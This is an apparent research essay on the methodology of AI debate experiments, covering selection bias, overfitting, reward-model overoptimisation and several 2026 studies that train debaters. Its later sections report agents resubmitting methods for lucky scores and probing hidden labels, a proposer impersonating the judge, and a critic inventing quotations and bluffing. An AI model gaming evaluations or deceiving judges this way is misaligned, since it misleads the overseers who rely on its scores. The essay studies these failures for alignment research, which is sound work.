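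El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. A debate protocol's score averages hundreds of verdicts, so very large chance errors are rare, and choosing protocols that scored well by chance mostly wastes effort and makes researchers overconfident. Debaters who search for arguments that fool the judge may do more damage, because a single argument can fool a judge completely. Testing on new questions corrects for lucky scores, but a debater's trick may work just as well on those questions.

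### Twenty protocols with the same accuracy

Suppose a team writes twenty variants of a protocol, all with a true accuracy of 75%, and tests each on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 5.7 points too high. The team would report an accuracy of nearly 81%, although it had found nothing better than what it started with.

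This calculation assumes that each variant gets its own questions. Usually they all get the same 200, and an easy set raises every score without helping one variant overtake another. If the errors in any two variants' scores have a correlation of *r*, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the difference between two scores usually varies about as much as a single score does. This implies an *r* of about 0.5, which would reduce the excess to 4.0 points.

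Variants that differ by only one rule may have more closely correlated errors. But Wang also found that when two models answer the same questions, most of the remaining noise typically comes from the models' answers changing between runs. Using the same questions doesn't remove that noise. Averaging several runs of each debate reduces it, but can't show whether the whole batch was unusually easy.

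If the team tests the winner on 200 new questions, the winner's expected score returns to 75%, because luck on the old questions doesn't carry over. The new score still has a standard error of 3.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a given size. Given Wang's estimate of the noise, a team would need about 1,600 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain.

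The true standard errors may be larger than the reported ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One possible cause, which Miller discusses, is that questions drawn in related groups carry less information than the same number of independent questions. Several questions about one QuALITY story form such a group.

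Real variants differ in true accuracy, so selecting among them can bring real progress. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and all of them are tested on the same questions, with *r* = 0.5. On average, the winner will score 5.5 points higher than the typical variant, and its true accuracy will be about 2.5 points higher.

A result that looks convincing may be due to chance if the team tried many rules. In the 500-question physics example, the team kept a rule that corrected 51 verdicts and spoiled 29. A useless rule that changed 80 verdicts would do at least that well about one time in a hundred. If the team tried twenty such rules, there would be about a one in six chance that at least one did that well.

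### Unequal tuning and convenient datasets

A team that tries twenty prompts for debate and one for consultancy will on average find debate 4 points ahead on shared questions, even if the two protocols are equally good. Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on competition mathematics in 2026, acknowledged that they had to some extent been aiming for a positive result and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. When Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave the judge a simpler prompt, debate's lead over consultancy fell by nearly half for one pair of models.

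Testing on new questions does not fully correct this bias. Tuning also makes a protocol better, so a carefully tuned debate protocol may still beat a barely tuned consultancy baseline on them. The gain is real, but it comes from the tuning, and the same work might have improved consultancy as much.

Researchers can also make debate look better through their choice of datasets. If debate had no effect on any of nine datasets, and each test had a 5% chance of showing a gain by luck, there would be a 37% chance of at least one gain. Kenton and colleagues reported all nine of their tasks in 2024, including those where debate did little, so readers can see how much the result depends on the task.

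Researchers have good reason to prefer questions that the judge finds hard, since debate cannot help a judge who is already right. But the way they select these questions can make debate seem to improve accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right about any question each time it answers. A team runs the judge once, keeps only the questions it got wrong, and then adds a debate that has no effect. The judge will get about 60% of these questions right, and the debate will seem to have caused the improvement. The team can avoid this mistake by running the judge alone again on the questions it kept.

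Model developers may also have optimised for a dataset before debate researchers use it. Wells and colleagues had trouble finding questions that were easy to score and still left room for improvement, because developers had already hill-climbed on many of them. A judge trained on similar questions may recognise the right answer without following the debate. The mistakes that remain after developers have optimised for a dataset may also differ from the mistakes models make on other work.

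### When AI agents run the loop

AI agents can run this kind of search much faster than people can. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a large test of agents that hill-climb on safety benchmarks. The agents were developing training methods, not debate protocols, but the search process is the same.

The study covered ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed training methods, used each one to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator tested the model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap between its original score and a perfect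 score the training had closed on each. It combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. The agents knew these benchmarks' names but could not see the test questions, and they were never told about one further benchmark.

Scores rose on all ten failures, and the top method for each also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one every time. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. They also note that the agents' score is biased upwards, since it is the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and had independent errors,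 the top score would be more than two and a half standard errors too high.

Agents given only one benchmark overfitted badly. One team optimized for a prompt-injection benchmark, which tests whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not used, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). Three more teams each optimized for a different jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods showed almost no average improvement on the benchmarks they had not been optimized for.

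Even with several benchmarks, the later stages of hill-climbing may have achieved little. Chen and colleagues tested a few methods from different places on the leaderboards for two failures, deception and prompt injection, in open-ended conversations scored from 1 (safest) to 10. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. With only four methods tested per failure, they could not tell whether progress had stopped or only slowed.

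The safeguards against side effects also had limits. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but its test of instruction-following used only 200 prompts and could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten passed the check. Drops in every model suggest a real decline that was too small for the check to detect in any one of them.

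Some agents resubmitted unchanged methods, hoping to get a higher score by chance. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were such resubmissions. Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was also a resubmission.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a problem closer to debate. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on the correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23, while nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could submit as many times as they liked, and some of them trained with many random seeds and kept the best result. Others worked out the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing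 whether the score rose. An agent tuning a debate protocol could similarly overfit by adding hints to the judge's instructions that happen to fit the test questions.

The gains transferred unevenly. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new datasets. Both worked on mathematics, but only one worked on code. At production scale, one of the top ideas improved results by half a point, which was within the noise.

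Letting an agent choose the datasets introduces biases of its own. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested the automated research system Agent Laboratory and found that its choice of datasets depended strongly on their position in the list.

### Do the gains survive on new tests?

Accuracy gains often carry over to new questions of the same kind if the original test was large. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, cite earlier studies in which improvements on heavily used machine-learning benchmarks mostly persisted on fresh test sets. They suggest this is because successful methods are simple. In their experiments on eight tasks, an AI agent developed a model with repeated feedback from a validation set, and a second agent tried to match it from a description of the method. A description of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, was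 usually enough. A description that short cannot contain much information about individual validation examples.

Bertran and colleagues also told agents to maximise the validation score at all costs and gave them access to the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents' validation result was more than 10% better than their result on unseen data. This advantage disappeared when a second agent had to work from a short description.

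This is encouraging for debate, because a protocol is also a short set of rules. But their validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, while many debate experiments use a few hundred questions. In one version of their method, an agent can submit 50 models and learns only whether each one beats the best so far. With 5,000 examples, they can guarantee that the score at the seventh improvement is within 4.7 points of its true value. With 200 questions, the same formula allows an error of more than 23 points. These are worst-case limits, and the usual error would be much smaller.

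Reusing a validation set has misled AI agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites a study of AI agents in machine-learning competitions, in which choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gain would come from luck on the test set, so it probably overstates how much the agents lost by overfitting.

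Gains are less likely to carry over when the new test requires something different. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) showed coding agents tests of a program's individual features but hid tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests. Programs written with Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests, and giving agents more time to search did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, though some of it may exist because making features work together is harder. A debate protocol could have the same weakness if a team tuned it on questions that each depend on a single dispute and then used it to judge a research paper with dozens of connected claims.

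Optimising a score does not always lead to overfitting. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote their own software and the best were selected by a numeric grade. The improvements showed no sign of overfitting the grade, and the agents reward-hacked less often on a type of programming task that the grade did not cover. The experiment could not identify which rewrites were responsible.

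Debate researchers therefore have reason to trust that a large difference in accuracy between protocols will hold on similar questions. A 3-point lead found after dozens of attempts on 200 questions is weak evidence that a protocol is better on similar questions, and weaker evidence that it is better on a new kind of task.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection is a sealed test set that the team uses only once, after choosing its protocol. The set has to be large. Comparing two protocols on 1,600 questions takes 3,200 judgments, more than six times as many as Carro and colleagues collected from people. Reading the sealed transcripts to find out why the judge went wrong also uses up the set, so the team needs other questions for development.

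A team can keep a sealed set useful for longer by hiding the scores and revealing only whether a new protocol beats the best so far. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents did as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores. Limiting feedback this way might do more harm in debate research, because designers learn a lot from reading the debates their protocol gets wrong.

Preregistration means writing down the protocol, baseline, datasets and method of analysis before seeing any results. Similarly, Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method in a short paper that they could not change afterwards. Preregistration prevents a team from inventing a new hypothesis to fit the data, but it doesn't remove selection bias. The best of 150 preregistered methods still comes out on top partly by luck, so the team must also report how many it tried. Preregistration makes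 surprising results harder to follow up, although the team can still do so if it labels them exploratory and tests them again.

Researchers can also compare a protocol with itself, which takes little extra work. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of null test, comparing two samples from the same model. A debate team could run one protocol twice under different names and compare the scores. If the scores differ by 3 points, a 3-point gain from a new rule is weak evidence that the rule helps.

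A fair baseline requires as much effort on consultancy as on debate, which can double the team's work. Equal effort is also hard to define, because debate has more roles and therefore more prompts to adjust. One solution is to give both protocols the same number of trials and amount of computing, and to assign the tuning of consultancy to researchers who expect it to win.

Replication on new tasks is the most informative remedy, but it usually takes the most work because it requires building a dataset that has reliable answers and is still difficult for models. Wen and colleagues recommend using several domains during the search and then testing on entirely new datasets. If the team revises its protocol after seeing the result on a new dataset, that dataset has become part of the tuning and can't serve as a new test again.

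## What happens when debaters are trained to win

A sealed test set can measure how well a team's protocol works with its current debaters, but training changes those debaters. A proposer in training writes more of whatever the judge has rewarded, so the judge soon reads solutions that were rare or absent when the team measured judge accuracy.

Suppose a proposer solves 60% of a set of problems correctly, and the judge accepts 80% of those solutions. Another 39% contain ordinary mistakes, and the judge accepts 20% of them. In the last 1%, the proposer reaches a wrong answer by citing a theorem that does not exist, and the judge accepts every one. To imitate training, let each kind of solution become more or less common in every round, in proportion to how often the judge accepts it:

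| Rounds of training | Solutions the judge accepts | Solutions that are correct | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 60% | 79% |
| 3 | 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 10 | 83% | 87% | 69% |
| 20 | 92% | 41% | 33% |
| 30 | 99% | 7% | 6% |

Training works very well for three rounds. But the judge slightly prefers solutions that use the invented theorem to correct ones, and each further round compounds the effect. Before training, only about two solutions in a 200-question test would use the theorem. If the judge had treated these solutions like any other mistake, its initial accuracy would have been 80.0% instead of 79.2%, and training would have made nearly all the solutions correct. That difference in accuracy is too small to detect with a test of ordinary size.

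### Over-optimising a learned reward

The same rise and fall occurs in ordinary RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a person and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. Then they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

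The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. For best-of-N, the curve followed a simple formula:

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point. The constant α describes how quickly the model improves at first, and β how much over-optimisation hurts it. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the entire gain has disappeared. For reinforcement learning, the last *d* in the formula becomes log *d*. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation.

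Gao and colleagues also found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning behave similarly when one plots the gold score against the score being optimised. This similarity is the main reason for using best-of-N, which takes less compute, as a proxy for training. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point to get the same result, and it peaks somewhat higher. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and that the formulas might fail for models that are.

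In debate, the proposer's reward also depends on an opponent, and a good opponent might expose the invented theorem. Earlier training experiments, such as the one in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, assigned debaters their sides, so they could not test whether training against an opponent keeps the proposer's solutions correct. Three studies in 2026 let the proposer write its own solution.

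### Best-of-N for both debaters

Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each question, its procedure works as follows:

1. A model writes 50 solutions.
2. A model writes 50 critiques of each solution.
3. The judge reads each solution with each critique and answers in one word whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes", as a share of its probability for "yes" and "no" together.
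4. For each solution, the procedure averages the judge's scores, giving most weight to the critiques that hurt the solution most. The weights are the chances that a critic who samples *m* critiques and keeps the most damaging would end up with each one.
5. The procedure then calculates the chance that a proposer who samples *n* solutions and keeps the one with the highest average would end up with each solution. Proposal accuracy is the sum of these chances over the correct solutions.

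A formula gives the chances without any more sampling. In a pool of *N* solutions, the one ranked *r*th from the bottom has a chance of

(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The same formula works for critiques, with the ranking reversed.

A small tree with three solutions and two critiques of each shows how this works:

| Solution | Correct? | Judge's score with no critique | With critique 1 | With critique 2 | Average of the two |
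|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| B | no | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | no | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

A proposer who picks at random is right one time in three. With best-of-three and no critic, the polished but wrong solution C ranks first and the correct solution, A, ranks second. The formula then gives A a 7/27 chance of being chosen, so accuracy falls to 26% even though the judge's score rises. With a critic but no selection among its critiques, A has the highest average score and a 19/27 chance of being chosen, so accuracy is 70%. Selecting the harsher critique lowers all three solutions' scores, but A still ranks first and accuracy stays at 70%.

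Selecting critiques would matter if C were harder to attack. Suppose C scored 0.80 with one critique and 0.45 with the other. Its average of 0.625 would beat A's, and accuracy would fall back to 26%. A critic who sampled two critiques and kept the harsher one would lower C's average to 0.54 and A's only to 0.575, which would return accuracy to 70%.

This method lets researchers build the tree once and then increase the pressure on either debater separately. It also works with models whose weights they cannot train. Arcadia Alignment regards success in this test as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training. The longer version, with 20 rebuttals to each critique, needs about 52,500 model calls per question, which cost roughly $500 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Leaving out the rebuttals cuts this to about 2,550 calls.

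### A critic helped, but a better-selected critic did not

Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions drawn from LiveCodeBench programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, and theorems to prove in the proof checker Lean. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

Optimising the proposer without a critic raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles, but on the programming problems the judge accepted more solutions and fewer of them were correct. Adding a critic reversed this decline and also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Longer thinking by the proposer could not explain the gains on programming and puzzles, though it worked better than debate on the proofs.

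Optimising the critic made almost no difference to average accuracy. Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that optimisation is useless, because the estimates become noisier as more weight falls on a few extreme critiques, and that noise would hide a small benefit. The critic may also have left too little room for improvement on these questions.

A follow-up comment on the study considers two reasons extra critiques may help: averaging them gives a steadier estimate of how good a solution is, or one of them is especially damaging. Averaging accounted for most of the benefit. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The critic therefore seems more like a panel of reviewers, each prompting the judge to look at the solution again, than like an opponent.

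Selection seemed to help on five of the ten programming questions, where a stronger critic could find an input that makes the program fail. In one case, the program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In one critique, the critic tried several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula fitted them, and the judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a more damaging critique, the critic said that the answer for two arms of length one is 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

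Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The walker takes one step to the first end, one step back, and on average three more to reach the other end. The critic found an input on which the program does fail, and won despite getting the arithmetic wrong. The verdict was correct, but it does not show that the judge could follow the calculation.

The small number of questions and the judge's one-word answers limit what these results can show. Arcadia Alignment chose the 28 questions because Sonnet usually failed them. It found similar trends on 30 questions chosen more randomly, and letting the judge reason before answering made little difference on the programming problems. The debaters could not reason privately, so critics sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to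 doubt the critics.

Best-of-N also limits how far a debater can change. Keeping the best of ten solutions can make any kind of solution at most ten times as common. A trick that appears once in 10,000 solutions would stay below one in 1,000, and it would probably not appear among the 50 sampled solutions. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update builds on the last. It can also carry a trick from one question to the next, whereas best-of-N starts afresh on each question.

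### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train debaters on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers compared four kinds of training. In the first, the judge read only the solution. In the second, the reward came from the correct answers, which should give the best possible result. The other two were debates, one with a single critique and one in which the proposer replied and the critic then had the last word. Each run took about 100 training steps and cost around $250. That is half the price of one question in the full best-of-N procedure, but the training runs used a much smaller model.

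Proposal accuracy rose in all four runs. The two debate runs reached final accuracies between those of the run trained on the judge alone and the run trained on the correct answers. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the results of the four runs were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge was already almost perfect at recognising correct solutions.

But in the longer debate with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge had begun to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, calling it incomplete or not a proper proof. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first critique, then attack the solution in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge also got worse, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

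Solutions can improve even while a judge rejects more and more of the good ones, probably because training rewards solutions relative to one another. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and rewarded each solution based on how much better it did than the average of the eight. If the critic makes the judge harsher towards all of them, the average falls too.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and three-quarters of the solutions are correct. Judge accuracy is 80%. The critic then learns to bluff, and the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Judge accuracy drops to 39%, worse than a coin toss. But a correct solution is still 15 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, down from 60, so training still pushes the proposer toward correct solutions, only more weakly. Arcadia Alignment makes the same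 point, that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

Rewarding solutions according to whether they beat a critic stops working if the critic wins every time, because correct and wrong solutions then earn the same reward. It also fails if the critic's bluffs work better against correct solutions than against wrong ones, as they might when correct solutions are longer or harder to follow.

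Wells and colleagues blame the debate's rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution and let it speak last. They suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that its critique is spurious, or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or just expose another problem. Their published results come from one random seed and one dataset, and they did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one.

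### Training with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest of the three studies. The debaters were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The proposer started out slightly less accurate than the judge but soon overtook it.

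A single model played both roles, and about half of each batch trained it as Alice and the rest as Bob. Bob's visible critique was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward for exceeding the limit. His private reasoning had no length limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak share of correct solutions on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
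| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. Comparing peaks may also favour debate slightly, since a run that stays near its best for longer has more chances of a lucky high score.

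The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the judge's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the correlation held up much longer.

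The transcripts show that, without the critic to prevent it, Alice learned to write comments approving her own solution as if they came from the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters remaining after lunch, given only that letter 8 of nine had already been typed. Alice assumed that letter 9 must come next and answered 128. She filled her solution with remarks that the logic was sound and that Bob could find no flaws. The judge repeated her argument and accepted it. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters.

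With Bob as critic, Alice stopped impersonating the judge, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct. Later he rarely did, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, because the reward overrode the instructions. This is another reason to distrust a score taken before training, since it would come from a critic who still conceded honestly.

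Kenton and colleagues also pitted checkpoints from nearby stages of training against each other. Alice improved against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not cycle through strategies that beat each other in turn. It remains unexplained why debate levelled off before reaching the accuracy achieved by training on correct answers.

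### A weaker judge and a second word for Alice

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more. With both, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge with a critique alone. Preliminary experiments with the normal judge had found no advantage in letting Alice reply.

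This is a reason not to discard rebuttals before training, even though Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found them useless in debates between finished models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

However, the arguments were poor. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge when she had no reply. When Alice did get a reply, she wrote in capitals and accused Bob of misconduct. The judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw both sides, and Alice's first solutions improved, but neither debater had learned to argue honestly.

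Kenton and colleagues partly accept this, because they intend to deploy only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they consider even a lying Bob consistent with the protocol if Alice's answers are correct. That is reasonable when one measures only Alice's mathematics. But Alice and Bob share their weights, so the model they intend to deploy has also spent half its training learning to win as Bob. None of the three studies measured whether this makes its other answers less honest.

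### When a fixed critic is enough

| Study | Optimisation | With no critic | With a critic | Did the critic need training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcadia Alignment | best-of-N | accuracy fell on programming, rose on puzzles | accuracy rose | no clear benefit |
| Wells and colleagues | reinforcement learning | accuracy rose least | accuracy rose more, verdicts got worse | not tested |
| Kenton and colleagues | reinforcement learning | accuracy rose, then fell | accuracy rose and held | apparently yes |

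Arcadia Alignment got nearly all of debate's benefit from a critic that was prompted but not trained. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that frozen critics worked no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. They concluded that the critic has to be trained alongside the debater it criticizes.

The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of optimisation. Together, a frozen critic and a frozen judge give Alice one fixed reward. It may be a better reward than the judge alone, but the curve that Gao and colleagues measured should still apply, with the peak further away. Best-of-ten may stop before the peak. A long training run goes past it, and only a critic that keeps learning can respond to Alice's new tricks. Some of Arcadia Alignment's curves had begun to bend downwards with a fixed critic, which fits this explanation, although the data are noisy.

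When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on only a fifth of their problems, what it learned about correct mathematics carried over poorly to unseen problems, but what it learned about pleasing the judge carried over much better. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific. Best-of-N cannot carry a trick found on one question over to another, so it probably understates how quickly training would defeat a fixed critic.

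Task difficulty also matters. On Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, a fixed critic left little room for improvement, so a better critic could barely improve the results. Wells and colleagues started with a proposer that had nearly mastered the problems, and they limited its outputs to 768 tokens, roughly 600 words. Kenton and colleagues think the artificial limit resulted from this early mastery, which they call a key difference from their own study. Their model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

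The fixed critics also differed slightly. Arcadia Alignment's procedure averages a solution's score with a fixed critic over up to 50 critiques, while the DeepMind training runs used only one critique per solution, which makes the score noisier. Training can average out some of this noise over many steps, so the noise seems more likely to slow Alice down than to mislead her, but it still puts the fixed critic at a disadvantage.

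These explanations could be tested by training one proposer against a fixed critic and another against a learning critic, on the same problems and with the same number of critiques per solution. If the amount of optimisation is what matters, the two should perform equally well at first and differently later. Neither published comparison is close to this test, since Arcadia Alignment did no training and DeepMind's frozen critics were part of a preliminary experiment.

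### What the word limit fixed

Before adding the word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw Bob's critiques grow longer until he won almost every debate. The judge seemed to take length as a sign of quality. They report that accuracy collapsed. If Bob's wins had only removed the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions, Alice should have stopped improving, not got worse. Either the few solutions that still won were disproportionately wrong, or training the shared model to play Bob made it worse at playing Alice, but nobody has established which.

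The word limit was an example of successful hill-climbing. The researchers ran the protocol, saw it fail, changed one rule and ran it again. The exact number does not seem to matter, since runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy. The result also suggests why Wells and colleagues saw their verdicts deteriorate. They allowed longer critiques, used a weaker judge, and gave the critic the last word in the longer debate.

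A team hill-climbing on judge accuracy before training would probably never have adopted the rule limiting Bob to 100 words, even though that rule later makes training work. An untrained Bob often admits that a solution is correct and has not yet learned that long critiques win. The limit would therefore only remove some useful explanations, so accuracy would stay the same or fall.

The 150-word limit may also hide a weakness, because some errors take longer to explain, especially to a judge who can't solve the problem. If Bob can't explain an error within the limit, Alice has no reason to avoid it, and she may drift towards such errors. This would rarely happen on competition problems with short solutions, but it could happen often with research papers, where a flaw might depend on how three sections fit together. Experimenters could check for it by planting errors that need explanations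 of different lengths and seeing which ones the judge still catches as training goes on.

The word limit gives Bob less space to exploit the judge's gullibility, but the judge is still just as gullible. With 150 words, Bob turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy held up. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training results in judge hacking by default unless the rules restrain the players. A stronger Bob may need less space to do the same damage, so a developer would have to recheck the limit with every new model.

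Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward him, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. His ability to recognise errors is therefore not the main obstacle. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy for him to learn from, or his arguments may too rarely change them. In either case, improving the judge might help more than further changes to what Bob is allowed to say.

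### Scoring a protocol under pressure

A team choosing between protocols should therefore measure how each one changes as the debaters are pushed harder to win. At each level of pressure, the team can record proposal accuracy, the judge's acceptance rates for correct and for wrong solutions, and how often the critic wins. Best-of-N takes little compute and can supply the first few levels, for example with one, two, five, ten and twenty samples. The team can then test the two or three best protocols with short training runs, since only training is likely to reveal a trick that works on every question.

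If the judge accepts more wrong solutions as training pressure grows, the proposer is hacking the judge. If the judge accepts fewer correct solutions, the critic is probably hacking it. As long as the judge accepts correct solutions clearly more often than wrong ones, the proposer still has a reason to be right, and a team might tolerate some bluffing from the critic. If that gap is shrinking, the protocol is in trouble even if proposal accuracy is still rising. A team can measure the critic's win rate without an answer key, so it can keep tracking that rate when it moves to questions nobody can check, where a critic that wins nearly every debate is also a warning sign.

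The team should also compare protocols at the same late stage of training, because finding each one's peak requires an answer key that developers will not have. Comparing them too early is just as misleading. In DeepMind's experiment, debate took longer to peak than the judge alone, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable. A team that compared the runs after the first few steps might well have dropped the critic.

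## Obfuscated arguments, a failure that accuracy averages can miss

Researchers can find out how a dishonest debater could win by training debaters or by asking skilled people to try. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI took the latter approach in the second half of 2019, with people as both debaters and judges. The team reasoned that if a layperson paid a physicist according to how good the answers looked, the physicist would have an incentive to give lazy or wrong ones. Rules that solved this problem for human experts might also work for training models.

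The researchers' first plan resembled many later studies. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and a large number of online workers would judge the transcripts. The researchers would then compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Even then, the debates didn't work reliably.

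So the researchers replaced the baselines with a target. Judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the transcript, and everyone involved should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. Checking this target was also quicker than making a statistical comparison, so the team could change the rules more often.

### Rules and ways around them

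The team ran debates, looked for the cause of any failure, wrote a rule to prevent it and started again. They planned to try to break any set of rules that seemed to work, using harder questions, more debates and perhaps a bounty for anyone who succeeded.

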